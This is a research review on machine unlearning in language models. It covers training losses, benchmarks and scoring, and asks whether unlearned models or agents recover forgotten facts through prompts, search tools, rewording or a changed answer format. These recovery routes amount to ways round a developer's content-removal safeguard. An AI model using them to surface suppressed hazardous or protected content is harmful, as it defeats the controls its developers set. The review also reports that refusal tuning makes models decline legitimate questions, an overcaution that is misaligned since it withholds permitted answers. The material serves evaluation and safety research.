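# Does making a language model forget a fact stop it from finding the fact again through search and tools?

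## What unlearning does to a model, and how a model can answer without remembering

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer states chosen information but keeps its other abilities. It is in demand because laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people request the erasure of their personal data, publishers object to models that reproduce their books, and some developers worry that models could help someone build a biological weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted text would achieve this, but it costs too much to do for each request. Unlearning methods therefore adjust the finished model's weights, the numbers set during training that the model uses to compute every reply.

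Researchers mostly test unlearning by asking the model questions. If it used to answer correctly and now does not, they count the information as forgotten. But many language models now also search the web, query databases and read documents that users upload, and any of these sources can supply a fact that unlearning removed from the weights.

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked an unlearned model where the novelist Stephen King was born. On its own, the model answered that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. With a search tool, it correctly answered Portland, Maine.

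The model probably recalled the birthplace rather than finding it by searching. It replied that the search had turned up nothing specific about a birthplace, then gave Portland "based on general knowledge". The fact had apparently stayed in the weights, and the change of setting was enough to bring it out. In a clearer case of lookup from the same paper, the unlearned model was asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, a collection that influenced King. Without tools it answered "R. L. Stewart", and with tools it correctly answered H. P. Lovecraft. But the original model had also got this wrong without tools, naming Robert Bloch, so although the example is good evidence of lookup, it is poor evidence that unlearning made the model forget. A correct answer from a model with a search tool can come from its weights or from the search, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

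### Where an answer can come from

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. When a model answers a question without using documents or tools, it is doing direct recall. Most research on unlearning measures only direct recall.

A model can also use any text in its prompt, the input it receives before it writes a reply. A user may paste in a page and ask about it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program uses the question to pick passages from a collection of documents and automatically adds them to the prompt. The model itself does no searching. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, point out that accuracy in such settings depends on both the knowledge stored in the model's parameters and how well it uses the supplied information.

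Tool calls let the model take part in the search. A language model can only produce text, so developers define a format for text that should be treated as an instruction. The model writes a short structured message that names a tool, such as an encyclopedia search, and gives its arguments, such as a search phrase. Software around the model recognises the message, runs the search and appends the output to the conversation. The model then runs again on the longer conversation and either writes another tool call or gives a final answer. A language model in this loop is called an agent.

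The full record of one run is a trajectory. Chen and colleagues write it as

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_K, o_K, y)$$

where $x$ is the question, each $a$ is an action (usually a tool call), each $o$ is the observation that the tool returned, and $y$ is the final answer. In the birthplace example, $x$ is the question about King, $a_1$ is a search on the themes of his stories, $o_1$ is a result with no birthplace in it, and $y$ contains Portland. In the Lovecraft example, the original model with tools needed two searches, and the second returned a Wikipedia entry that names Lovecraft as the author of "The Lurking Fear". Here the answer plainly stands in the observations. Chen and colleagues measure leakage in $y$ alone. That is a reasonable choice if the worry is what a user gets to read, though it leaves the origin of the answer open.

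Agents may also keep notes between conversations. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, describe an agent as $(f_\theta, M, T, \pi)$, where $f$ is a language model with weights $\theta$, $M$ is a stored memory, $T$ is a set of tools, and $\pi$ is a policy that governs when the agent answers, reads or updates its memory, or calls a tool. Ordinary unlearning changes $\theta$ but not the memory or the tools. It can still affect the policy, because in practice the same network determines whether the agent searches and how it interprets the results.

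### What training changes

Every method described here uses a forget set, the examples whose content the model should lose. Most also use a retain set, the examples whose content it should keep. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) state in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, after unlearning, the model should behave like one trained only on the retain set.

In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the model before unlearning. $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ are averages over the forget set and the retain set. Each formula is a loss, a number that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights. Peng and colleagues note that most of these losses combine a forget term, which makes the model worse on the forget set, with an optional retain term, which limits changes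 elsewhere. The methods differ mainly in the forget term, which determines what the model does when the forgotten fact appears again in a document or a search result.

### Methods that lower the probability of the answer

Gradient ascent is the simplest. Normal training raises the probability of the correct answer; gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards.

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

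The loss falls as the probability of the true answer falls, and it has no lower limit. At a probability of 0.01 the logarithm is about −4.6, and at 0.0001 it is about −9.2. The gradient, which sets how much each training step changes the model, also stays at roughly full strength after the model has lost the answer. The model drifts away from its starting point and ends up writing gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. In their smallest test, gradient ascent did best at the sixth training step and then got drastically worse. Anyone who uses it therefore has to stop at the right step, and the researchers found no pattern in when that step comes.

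Gradient difference adds a counterweight.

$$L_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_R\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first term lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set, and the second is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. KL minimisation keeps the same forget term but uses a different second term to keep the model close to the original.

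$$L_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_R\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. KL minimisation uses it to keep the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's, including its mistakes, while gradient difference trains the model on the correct answers in that set. Neither method guarantees that the model will still write coherently. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that models produced gibberish after two passes over the forget set, even with retain data in the loss. One sample from KL minimisation starts as a plausible sentence about an author's next book and then repeats the word "running".

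Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' own repair of gradient ascent.

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The ratio compares the current probability of the true answer with its probability before unlearning, and the added 1 gives the loss a floor. As a result the push fades once the answer has become unlikely. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight

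$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

which equals 1 at the start. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and an answer of twenty tokens (words or pieces of words), and suppose that training has made each token ten times less likely. The whole answer is then $10^{20}$ times less likely, the ratio raised to the power $\beta$ is 0.01, and $W$ is about 0.02. The pressure has almost gone. As $\beta$ approaches zero the fading disappears and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves away from the starting weights in proportion to the number of steps, and NPO only in proportion to its logarithm.

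Gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and NPO all lower the probability of one answer without specifying what the model should say instead. Using NPO with a retain term, Zhang and colleagues mostly got fluent sentences in the right form but with the wrong content. Lin and colleagues likewise describe fabricated answers, rather than refusals, from models unlearned with gradient difference, KL minimisation and NPO. Such answers give the user no sign that anything is missing.

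The name of a method also doesn't specify exactly how a model was trained, so two papers that both report on NPO may have trained rather different models. Zhang and colleagues found that NPO removed the targeted knowledge better as they raised the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2, but worse again at 5. Chen and colleagues list only forget data for their gradient ascent and NPO runs on facts about public figures.

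### Methods that replace the answer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) was originally a method for training chatbots on human preferences, where each example pairs a better reply with a worse one. For unlearning, the worse reply is the true answer, $y^-$, and the better reply is a false but plausible answer, $y^+$.

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{r(y^+)}{r(y^-)}\right)\right]$$

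$r(y)$ is the ratio that NPO also uses, an answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the counterfactual answer becomes more probable relative to the true one than it was before unlearning. The loss depends only on this relative change, so training can reduce it by making the counterfactual answer more probable, the true one less probable, or both. Chen and colleagues draw the preferred replies from a corpus of counterfactual text, but the name DPO also covers methods that use other preferred replies. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models trained with DPO tended to say "I don't know", even to commonsense questions.

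Refusal tuning pairs each question in the forget set with a stock refusal and trains the model on these pairs in the usual way, so the true answer is not part of the loss.

$$L_{\text{refuse}} = -\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x)\right]$$

Maini and colleagues train the model to reply with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer", and add a loss on the retain set. They call the method preference optimisation, while Chen and colleagues call it rejection tuning. This training makes the true answer less probable only by making the refusal more probable. A model that has learned to decline a question may still hold the answer, so refusal tuning is hard to interpret as forgetting. The model may also start declining questions on related subjects that it should answer.

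*UNDIAL* (2024) builds its replacement from the model's own predictions. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. UNDIAL subtracts a fixed amount $\gamma$ from the original score of the token that the model should unlearn.

$$\text{logit}_{\text{adjusted}} = \text{logit}_{\text{original}} - \gamma\, e_{x_t}$$

The symbol $e_{x_t}$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the true token, so only that token's score changes. The method converts the adjusted scores back into probabilities and trains the model to match them, with cross-entropy (a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions) as the loss. If the original model gives the true token a probability of 90 per cent, setting $\gamma = 5$ lowers the target for that token to about 6 per cent. The other tokens share the rest in their old proportions, so the runner-up usually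 becomes the most likely token.

Gradient ascent and UNDIAL both lower the probability of an answer, but gradient ascent has no end point. UNDIAL trains the model toward a complete set of target probabilities, and once the model matches them, training has nothing left to change. *UNDIAL* attributes the method's stability to this fixed target. Peng and colleagues suspect that the target also matters for lookup, because some unlearning methods also stop a model from using the fact when it appears in context, and UNDIAL does this less than most.

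### A method that disturbs how the model processes the topic

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, does not work on answers at all. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed it to remove hazardous knowledge. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes up. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, describe RMU's loss in words, which one can write as

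$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|^2$$

where $h(x)$ stands for the activations at one chosen layer, $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets its size. When the input resembles the forget set, training drives the activations toward this meaningless target. When the input comes from the retain set, the second term keeps them close to what the original model would have computed, and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts.

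The later layers then receive noise instead of information about the topic. The model can no longer make sense of the subject, or at least its later layers get little help in doing so, but no particular answer has lost probability to another. The training loss does not distinguish between questions and documents about the topic. One would therefore expect RMU to interfere with a search result on the subject as much as with a question, and refusal tuning, which trains only on questions, to interfere less. Experiments may or may not bear this out. Separately, Chen and colleagues found that unlearned agents with tools recover many of the facts.

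### The benchmarks

For TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write twenty questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 in all, from set attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. Researchers first train a model on the whole set and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, researchers know exactly where the model got its information, and can also train a second model that never saw the forgotten authors. The main test compares the probabilities that the two models assign to correct and incorrect answers. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test cannot tell the models apart. The methods that Maini and colleagues tried almost never reached that threshold, and those that did well on larger forget sets left the model unusable. Zhang and colleagues later reported that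 NPO with a retain term passed the test for 10 per cent of the authors while keeping most of the model's usefulness. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

Using invented authors both helps and complicates a study of lookup. No encyclopedia has an entry on them, so a researcher who wants an agent to find them has to build the web pages first. Lin and colleagues did this with an offline collection of profiles.

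*RWKU* (2024), the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark, instead uses 200 famous people from Wikipedia, such as Stephen King, and checked that common models already held the facts about them. It has 13,131 questions on what the model should forget: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 plain questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts, which are worded to draw the fact out. Another 11,379 questions cover neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep. Chen and colleagues combine the three types of forgetting question into one score, weighted by the number of questions. Adversarial prompts make up just over half of the total, so they affect the score most, and a method can do well on plain questions without changing it much. The benchmark suits experiments with agents because any search engine can find these facts.

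MUSE covers copyrighted text and has two versions, one built on news articles and the other, Books, on the Harry Potter novels. Only Books is relevant here. According to *MUSE* (2024), GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts and was instructed to write ones that common knowledge would not be enough to answer, each with a short phrase copied exactly from the text as its answer. One question asks what Harry puts in his mouth before he wades into the lake (gillyweed). Chen and colleagues first trained their models further on both the text to be forgotten and the text to be kept, then made them unlearn the text to be forgotten, so their results concern recently refreshed knowledge.

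WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for hazardous knowledge. In a typical set-up, described in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the forget set consists of relevant papers and documents, the retain set is general text from Wikipedia, and the score is the share of questions answered correctly. Blind guessing gives about 25 per cent, so a score well below that suggests something other than ignorance. Doshi and Stickland tested Zephyr-7B after unlearning with RMU and found that its accuracy on the biology questions had fallen from 66 to 15 per cent. The unlearned model often failed to name an option, but when it did name one, it was right 39 per cent of the time.

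### How the scores work

Researchers most commonly compare a model's free-form answer with the reference answer using ROUGE-L recall. This measure takes the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides the sequence's length by the length of the reference. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) and Chen and colleagues use it for RWKU, and Maini and colleagues use it for TOFU.

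$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{length of longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of reference}}$$

Lin and colleagues use token-level F1 instead. It ignores word order and counts the words that the two texts share.

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{number of shared words}}{\text{words in model's answer} + \text{words in reference}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and papers often multiply them by 100. On the forget set, a lower score counts as better forgetting.

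For example, one TOFU question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The reference answer is the ten-word sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". The table scores three possible replies.

| Reply | Correct? | ROUGE-L recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance. | No | 8/10 = 0.80 | 16/19 = 0.84 |
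| Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction. | Yes | 5/10 = 0.50 | 10/19 = 0.53 |
| Historical Fiction. | Yes | 2/10 = 0.20 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

The wrong reply gets the highest score and the shortest correct one gets the lowest. This is a problem in a test of forgetting, especially because NPO tends to produce sentences of the right shape with the wrong fact in them. Short references cause less trouble for ROUGE-L recall. If the reference is "Portland, Maine", the reply "Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine" scores 1, and a wrong city scores 0 or close to it. Token F1 penalises the extra words and gives the same correct reply 4/9, or 0.44. Answers in RWKU and MUSE Books are mostly short, so their scores are easier to interpret than TOFU's as a sign that the reply contained the answer. Even there, ROUGE-L recall favours agents that copy long search results into their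 replies, because it never penalises length and the extra text has more chances to match the reference.

A model that has never seen the facts TOFU tests can still score well above zero. Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 in ROUGE-L recall before it was trained on facts about the authors in the questions, and 0.98 after. Phi-1.5, a smaller model, scored 0.44 before and 0.87 after. Much of the early score presumably comes from names and phrases that the model could copy from the question. A model that scores near 0.4 on TOFU after unlearning may therefore have forgotten all the facts, while one that scores near zero has more likely stopped writing proper sentences.

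## Why forgetting in the weights need not prevent lookup, and when lookup counts as a failure

At best, unlearning could leave a model as if it had never seen the unwanted text. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even such a model could produce the unwanted content, because a user can teach it the missing knowledge in the prompt. Language models can pick up a new task or concept from a description in their input, with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Shumailov and colleagues call it "ununlearning" when it supplies knowledge that a model has lost or never had.

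The paper's main example is a model that understands animals through six basic concepts: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is a big striped thing that gallops. Suppose a developer wants a model that can't reason about tigers, and removes that concept perfectly. The model keeps "big" and "striped" because it needs them for zebras. A user can then describe a big striped cat in the prompt, and the model can answer questions about it. Removing "striped" too would prevent this, but the model could then no longer reason about zebras.

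The case that worries them is a bomb. A developer might delete every text that mentions bombs and keep enough chemistry for school essays. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a user could then describe the properties of a bomb under another name, and that a model with good reasoning skills could work out the rest from the chemistry it still has. They write the general claim as

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

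where $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ is the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ is the knowledge that the developer removed. With the right prompt, the unlearned model gives about the same answers as the original. They conclude that developers also have to filter what goes into a model and what comes out, although filters have limits too, since the harm in a query can depend on its context.

### What the argument assumes

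*UnUnlearning* contains illustrations but no experiment, so its conclusion depends on its assumptions about what models can do. For the conclusion to hold, someone has to supply the missing information, and the model has to have kept the concepts that information builds on and reason well enough to combine the two. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models can't solve every task perfectly from a description.

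How much a model must reason to recover a forgotten fact depends on what the developer removed. A model can work out many of an animal's traits from the description "a big striped cat", but it can't infer that Stephen King was born in Portland from what it knows about novelists and Maine. The prompt has to contain a fact like that, and then the model only has to read it.

In the examples in *UnUnlearning*, the user supplies the missing knowledge, so they must already understand the removed concept well enough to describe it. This would be pointless for a plain fact such as a birthplace, because a user who types in "Portland" learns nothing when the model repeats it. If the model has a search tool, the user needs only the question. Plain facts, where the paper's original argument has little practical force, then become the easiest to recover.

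The argument also depends on the model still being able to use what it reads after unlearning. That is a safe assumption for a model retrained from scratch, which can learn to read from all the remaining text. An imperfect method may leave more of the fact in the weights, but it may also damage the model's ability to use the fact when it appears in the prompt. Peng and colleagues found that models unlearned with RMU answered almost no questions correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. Shumailov and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the problem "can only be exacerbated" when removal is imperfect.

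*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) offers weaker evidence in the same direction. Gradient ascent cut Yi-6B's score from 78.90 to zero, and placing five examples from the forget set in the prompt raised it only to 0.01. The five examples may not have contained the answers to the test questions, and gradient ascent can leave a model unable to write properly. Still, a badly damaged model may be less able to recover a fact through lookup than a cleanly retrained one.

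### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two goals that people call "unlearning", which are removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. A longer version of the paper (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) defines removal as retraining without the data, or using a procedure that takes less compute and provably gives the same or a similar result. Suppression includes further training that makes an output less likely, as well as filters placed around the model. By this definition, gradient ascent, NPO, refusal tuning and RMU are all suppression, even though they change the weights. Bogen and colleagues think such methods have more in common with alignment, the training that steers a model's behaviour, than with unlearning.

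Removing information from a model and stopping the model from producing it are different goals, and achieving one does not achieve the other. A model trained to withhold a phone number may still contain it, and one retrained without the number may still produce it because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues give an example from image generation. The developers of CommonCanvas trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model can still draw him because the training set included people's own photographs from places like Disney World. Anyone who wants to remove Mickey Mouse from a model has to decide whether to exclude such photographs too.

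The prompt can make this worse. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one woman's data but keeps the data of many similar people. If a user then types in her address and some demographic details and asks about her health, the model may combine these with what it learned from the other people's data and infer a condition that neither the prompt nor the training data stated. Bogen and colleagues note that even a wrong inference can violate her privacy.

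Bogen and colleagues cite *UnUnlearning* here, but they claim only that removal gives no guarantee about outputs. This is easier to defend because a single counterexample is enough to establish it. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov and colleagues claim that the unlearned model can do about as well as the original. That has to be measured, and the result may differ between unlearning methods.

### From question to answer

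A simple chain, this reference's own, helps to show where an unlearning method can act and where it can't:

$$P(\text{answer}) = r + (1 - r)\cdot s \cdot f \cdot u$$

Here $r$ is the probability that the model recalls the fact from its weights. If it doesn't, $s$ is the probability that it searches, $f$ is the probability that the search finds a text with the answer, and $u$ is the probability that the model uses that text correctly. All the numbers in the table are invented.

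| Case | r | s | f | u | P(answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| After unlearning, same rate of searching | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| After unlearning, more searching | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| Retrained without the fact, more searching | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| After unlearning that also damages use of the text | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

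If unlearning cuts recall from 0.6 to 0.1 and the model searches more often as a result, the chance of a correct answer drops only from 0.76 to 0.68. If the model kept searching at the old rate, the chance would drop to 0.46, and without tools it would drop from 0.6 to 0.1. The increase in searching is a realistic assumption, since Chen and colleagues found that agents generally used tools more often on forgotten questions after unlearning.

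The retrained model illustrates the argument of *UnUnlearning*. Its recall is zero, yet it still answers correctly 65 per cent of the time. A method that reduces only recall cannot lower the chance of a correct answer below $s \cdot f \cdot u$, which is 0.648 here. Near that floor, cutting recall by another 0.1 lowers the chance by only 0.035. To lower it further, a developer has to make the model search less, find less or make less use of what it finds. In the last case in the table, the model makes less use of what it finds, and the chance falls to 0.13.

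Different kinds of experiment hold different parts of the chain fixed.

| Kind of test | Held fixed | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with no outside help | s = 0 | r |
| Retraining or inspecting the weights | No lookup involved | How far r could rise again |
| The fact placed in the prompt | s = f = 1 | r + (1 − r)u |
| An agent that must search | s = 1 | r + (1 − r)fu |
| An agent that may search | Nothing | The whole chain |
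| A deployed chatbot, seen from outside | Nothing | The whole chain, plus any filters |

A test that puts the fact in the prompt comes closest to measuring $u$, but some of the correct answers may come from memory. One can correct for this with

$$u = \frac{P - r}{1 - r}$$

If a model answers 10 per cent of questions without the text and 91 per cent with it, $u$ is 0.81/0.9, or 0.9. The separation is harder with an agent, because a low score can mean that the model did not search, that the search found nothing, or that the model misread a good result. The agent's trajectory would help to show which of these happened.

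The chain is too simple in at least two ways. It treats recall as the same with and without tools, though the example of King's birthplace suggests they can differ. It also implies that access to search can never lower the score, but in the tests by Lin and colleagues, adding web search lowered F1 on both the forget set and the retain set in all six combinations of model and method. Irrelevant results may have distracted the models, or the answers may have become wordier, which F1 penalises.

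### Two standards of success

Suppose that an unlearned model looks up a forgotten fact and answers correctly. Whether the unlearning failed depends on what it was for.

Peng and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, want a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Such a model would still read a document and answer from it. It would also search for facts it lacks, so extra searching after unlearning should be expected. By this standard, the agent that looked up H. P. Lovecraft behaved correctly, and a model that produces gibberish when shown the answer is defective.

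The other possible goal is to keep the content from ever reaching the user. Under that goal, a correct answer is a failure even if the model cites a web page for it or its weights contain no trace of the fact.

One model can't fully meet both standards, forgetting a fact and withholding it when it appears in a search result. To withhold the fact, the model has to recognise it as one to withhold, and a model that had never encountered it would have no reason to treat it differently from any other. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with filters. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has probably learned from pictures of Spider-Man, so removing the information from the model may still leave it in the system. Shumailov and colleagues add that refusals can reveal information, since a model that declines to give a particular chemical recipe may show a malicious user which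 recipes are worth pursuing.

### Privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge

For privacy, whether lookup counts as a failure depends largely on what the person objected to. If she never agreed to have her data used for training, removing it may be all she is owed. Bogen and colleagues say that later inferences about her may then be acceptable if they rest on data the company processed with proper consent. Peng and colleagues consider a user who supplies his own personal records and wants help with them. Making the model unable to read those records would be an odd way to protect his privacy.

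But when a stranger asks an agent to find out where someone lives, the harm comes from the lookup, and forgetting in the weights does little to prevent it. Erasure law has sometimes dealt with lookup directly. In 2019, for example, the EU's Court of Justice told Google to hide certain search results without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude privacy from their argument in *UnUnlearning*, so the paper doesn't prove that unlearning can't satisfy an erasure request.

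Copyright in the United States protects how a work expresses something, but not the facts and ideas in it. Someone who uploads a chapter and asks what happens in it is therefore in a different legal position from someone who has an agent fetch the chapter and reproduce it in full. Even reproduction is not always infringement, because the fair use defence depends on the circumstances. Bogen and colleagues say that no unlearning method they describe can judge whether a use is fair.

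This makes scores on MUSE Books hard to interpret as evidence about copyright. The benchmark counts it as leakage if a model says that Harry puts gillyweed in his mouth. The legal status of an invented detail like this is less clear than that of a real-world fact such as a birthplace, but a one-word answer reproduces far less of the book than a copied page does. A test of how much of the original wording an agent reproduces would be closer to the legal question.

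The case for preventing a model from using a document is much better when the knowledge is hazardous. If an answer helps someone make a weapon, it makes little difference whether the model remembered it or read it. The user could have found the same page with an ordinary search engine, and Bogen and colleagues leave open how much a model adds to that. But they describe a user who already has a recipe and can't follow its finer points, which the model then explains. In that case the danger lies mainly in the model's ability to work with the text, which is $u$ in the chain, so a method that damages this ability on dangerous topics is useful. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP don't measure this kind of open-ended help.

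*Deep Ignorance* (2025) comes fairly close to the case of a model that never saw the material. The researchers filtered text on hazardous biology out of the data before training. They also released a version with an extra safeguard, circuit breaking, added after training, and report that this version better resists in-context attacks. If the safeguard made a difference, filtering alone presumably left the model somewhat vulnerable to such attacks, as one would expect from *UnUnlearning*.

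Both forgetting and blocking lookup have limits. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few people would want a model that has forgotten that curriculum or can't read a chemistry textbook.

### Who supplies the text and who controls the tools

Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues draw opposite practical conclusions, so one team could count a model as a success when the other would count it as a failure. Peng and colleagues want low recall and a high $u$, and they add a term to the training loss to keep $u$ high. Chen and colleagues want the final answer to omit the forgotten content even when the agent has tools, so they train the model not to look for that content or repeat it.

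Peng and colleagues limit their argument to content that is "benign but protected", such as book chapters and a user's own records. Their argument is persuasive for this kind of content. A company that deletes a customer's records from a model has no obvious reason to stop the same customer from asking about them. They also accept that the right balance depends on the use, and that stricter removal may call for stronger forgetting.

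Training a model to use forgotten content when it appears in the prompt, as they propose, has the weakness that it restores this ability for everyone. A model usually can't tell whether the person who pasted in a record is the record's owner or a stranger, or whether a passage came from a licensed copy. The provider would have to check permissions somewhere else, for example in the software that decides which documents a user can open.

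Chen and colleagues consider a provider that doesn't control the agent built around its model. The provider trains the model to forget certain content and releases the weights, then someone else builds the agent and chooses its prompts, tools and data sources. In their example, a provider suppresses memorised text from copyrighted books, and a developer then uses the model in a writing assistant with web search. The provider can't count on the developer's tools to exclude the books. Bogen and colleagues similarly note that a model with openly released weights can't enforce filters by itself, so whoever deploys it has to add them. A provider that wants a restriction to stay with the model has to train it into the weights.

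Chen and colleagues cast the developer as an adversary trying to recover the forgotten content. This is harder to accept, because a developer who controls the search tool can read what it returns or use another model that has not been unlearned. Preventing the model from recovering plain facts does little to stop such a developer. It makes more sense as protection against careless developers, whose users see only the final answer, or for material that the developer would need the model's help to understand.

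Chen and colleagues concede that not every answer from a cited source is an unlearning failure. They limit their claim to cases where someone requires the content to be removed or kept from users and the provider can't ensure that third-party tools comply. In those cases, a citation shows where the content came from, but the user has still seen it. This is right if such a duty exists and falls on the provider, but neither is obvious for their own test on public figures, since any encyclopedia gives Stephen King's birthplace. Shumailov and colleagues leave open who is responsible when a user supplies harmless information and the model draws a harmful conclusion from it. Bogen and colleagues expect judges and regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, rather than to demand that the content never appear.

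## Tests that change the question but give the model no outside help

How much a model recalls on its own, $r$ in the chain above, matters under either standard of success. Researchers usually estimate it by asking the model each benchmark question once, in English. A user may word the question differently, ask in Hindi or request a second answer. If the model then states the fact, $r$ was higher than the benchmark estimate.

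If a model states a supposedly forgotten fact that nobody supplied, unlearning did not fully remove it, unless the model guessed. Comparing the model with one that never saw the fact shows how often such guesses are correct. A failure to state the fact doesn't prove that it is gone, because some untried wording might still bring it out. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that the test itself may introduce the information, which is a more serious worry for tests that retrain the weights.

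### Rewording and change of format

A model may fail to say when Stephen King was born but still pick 1947 from a list. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) measured this for 200 famous people in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*. They compared the probability of the correct answer before and after unlearning in four formats, including one where the model had to spell out its answer character by character. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

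| | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before unlearning | 46% | 77% | 71% | 42% |
| Relative fall, gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| Relative fall, NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Relative fall, refusal tuning | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Relative fall, DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |

Refusal tuning and DPO train on questions and answers, and they work best on direct questions. Gradient ascent and NPO train on plain text and lower the probability of particular tokens. Those tokens don't include the letter that answers a multiple-choice question, such as "B", or the tokens used to spell out an answer letter by letter.

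The multiple-choice column slightly understates the forgetting, because blind guessing would still get about 25 per cent of answers right if each question has four options. The largest possible fall is therefore 65 per cent, of which refusal tuning achieved about 9 per cent and gradient ascent about 31 per cent. Refusal tuning's good result on direct questions overstates the forgetting, because the method also cut the probability of correct answers about other people, whom the model should have remembered, by 48 per cent. Much of the apparent forgetting is therefore a general tendency to decline questions.

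Rewording questions without changing their format has a similar but smaller effect. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used nine paraphrases of each RWKU question and added some unrelated questions to the prompt. It counted a fact as forgotten only if every reply omitted it. This raised measured accuracy on the forget set by 6 to 28 per cent, depending on the unlearning method. It also raised accuracy by 17 per cent for the original model, which had not undergone unlearning, so part of the increase must come from giving the model more attempts.

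Some newer unlearning methods may hold up better when the question format changes. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports that, in fill-in-the-blank form, the model gives forgotten TOFU answers a probability near zero, with little damage to other answers. But the method's developers ran this test themselves, and it covers only the formats they chose.

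### Other languages

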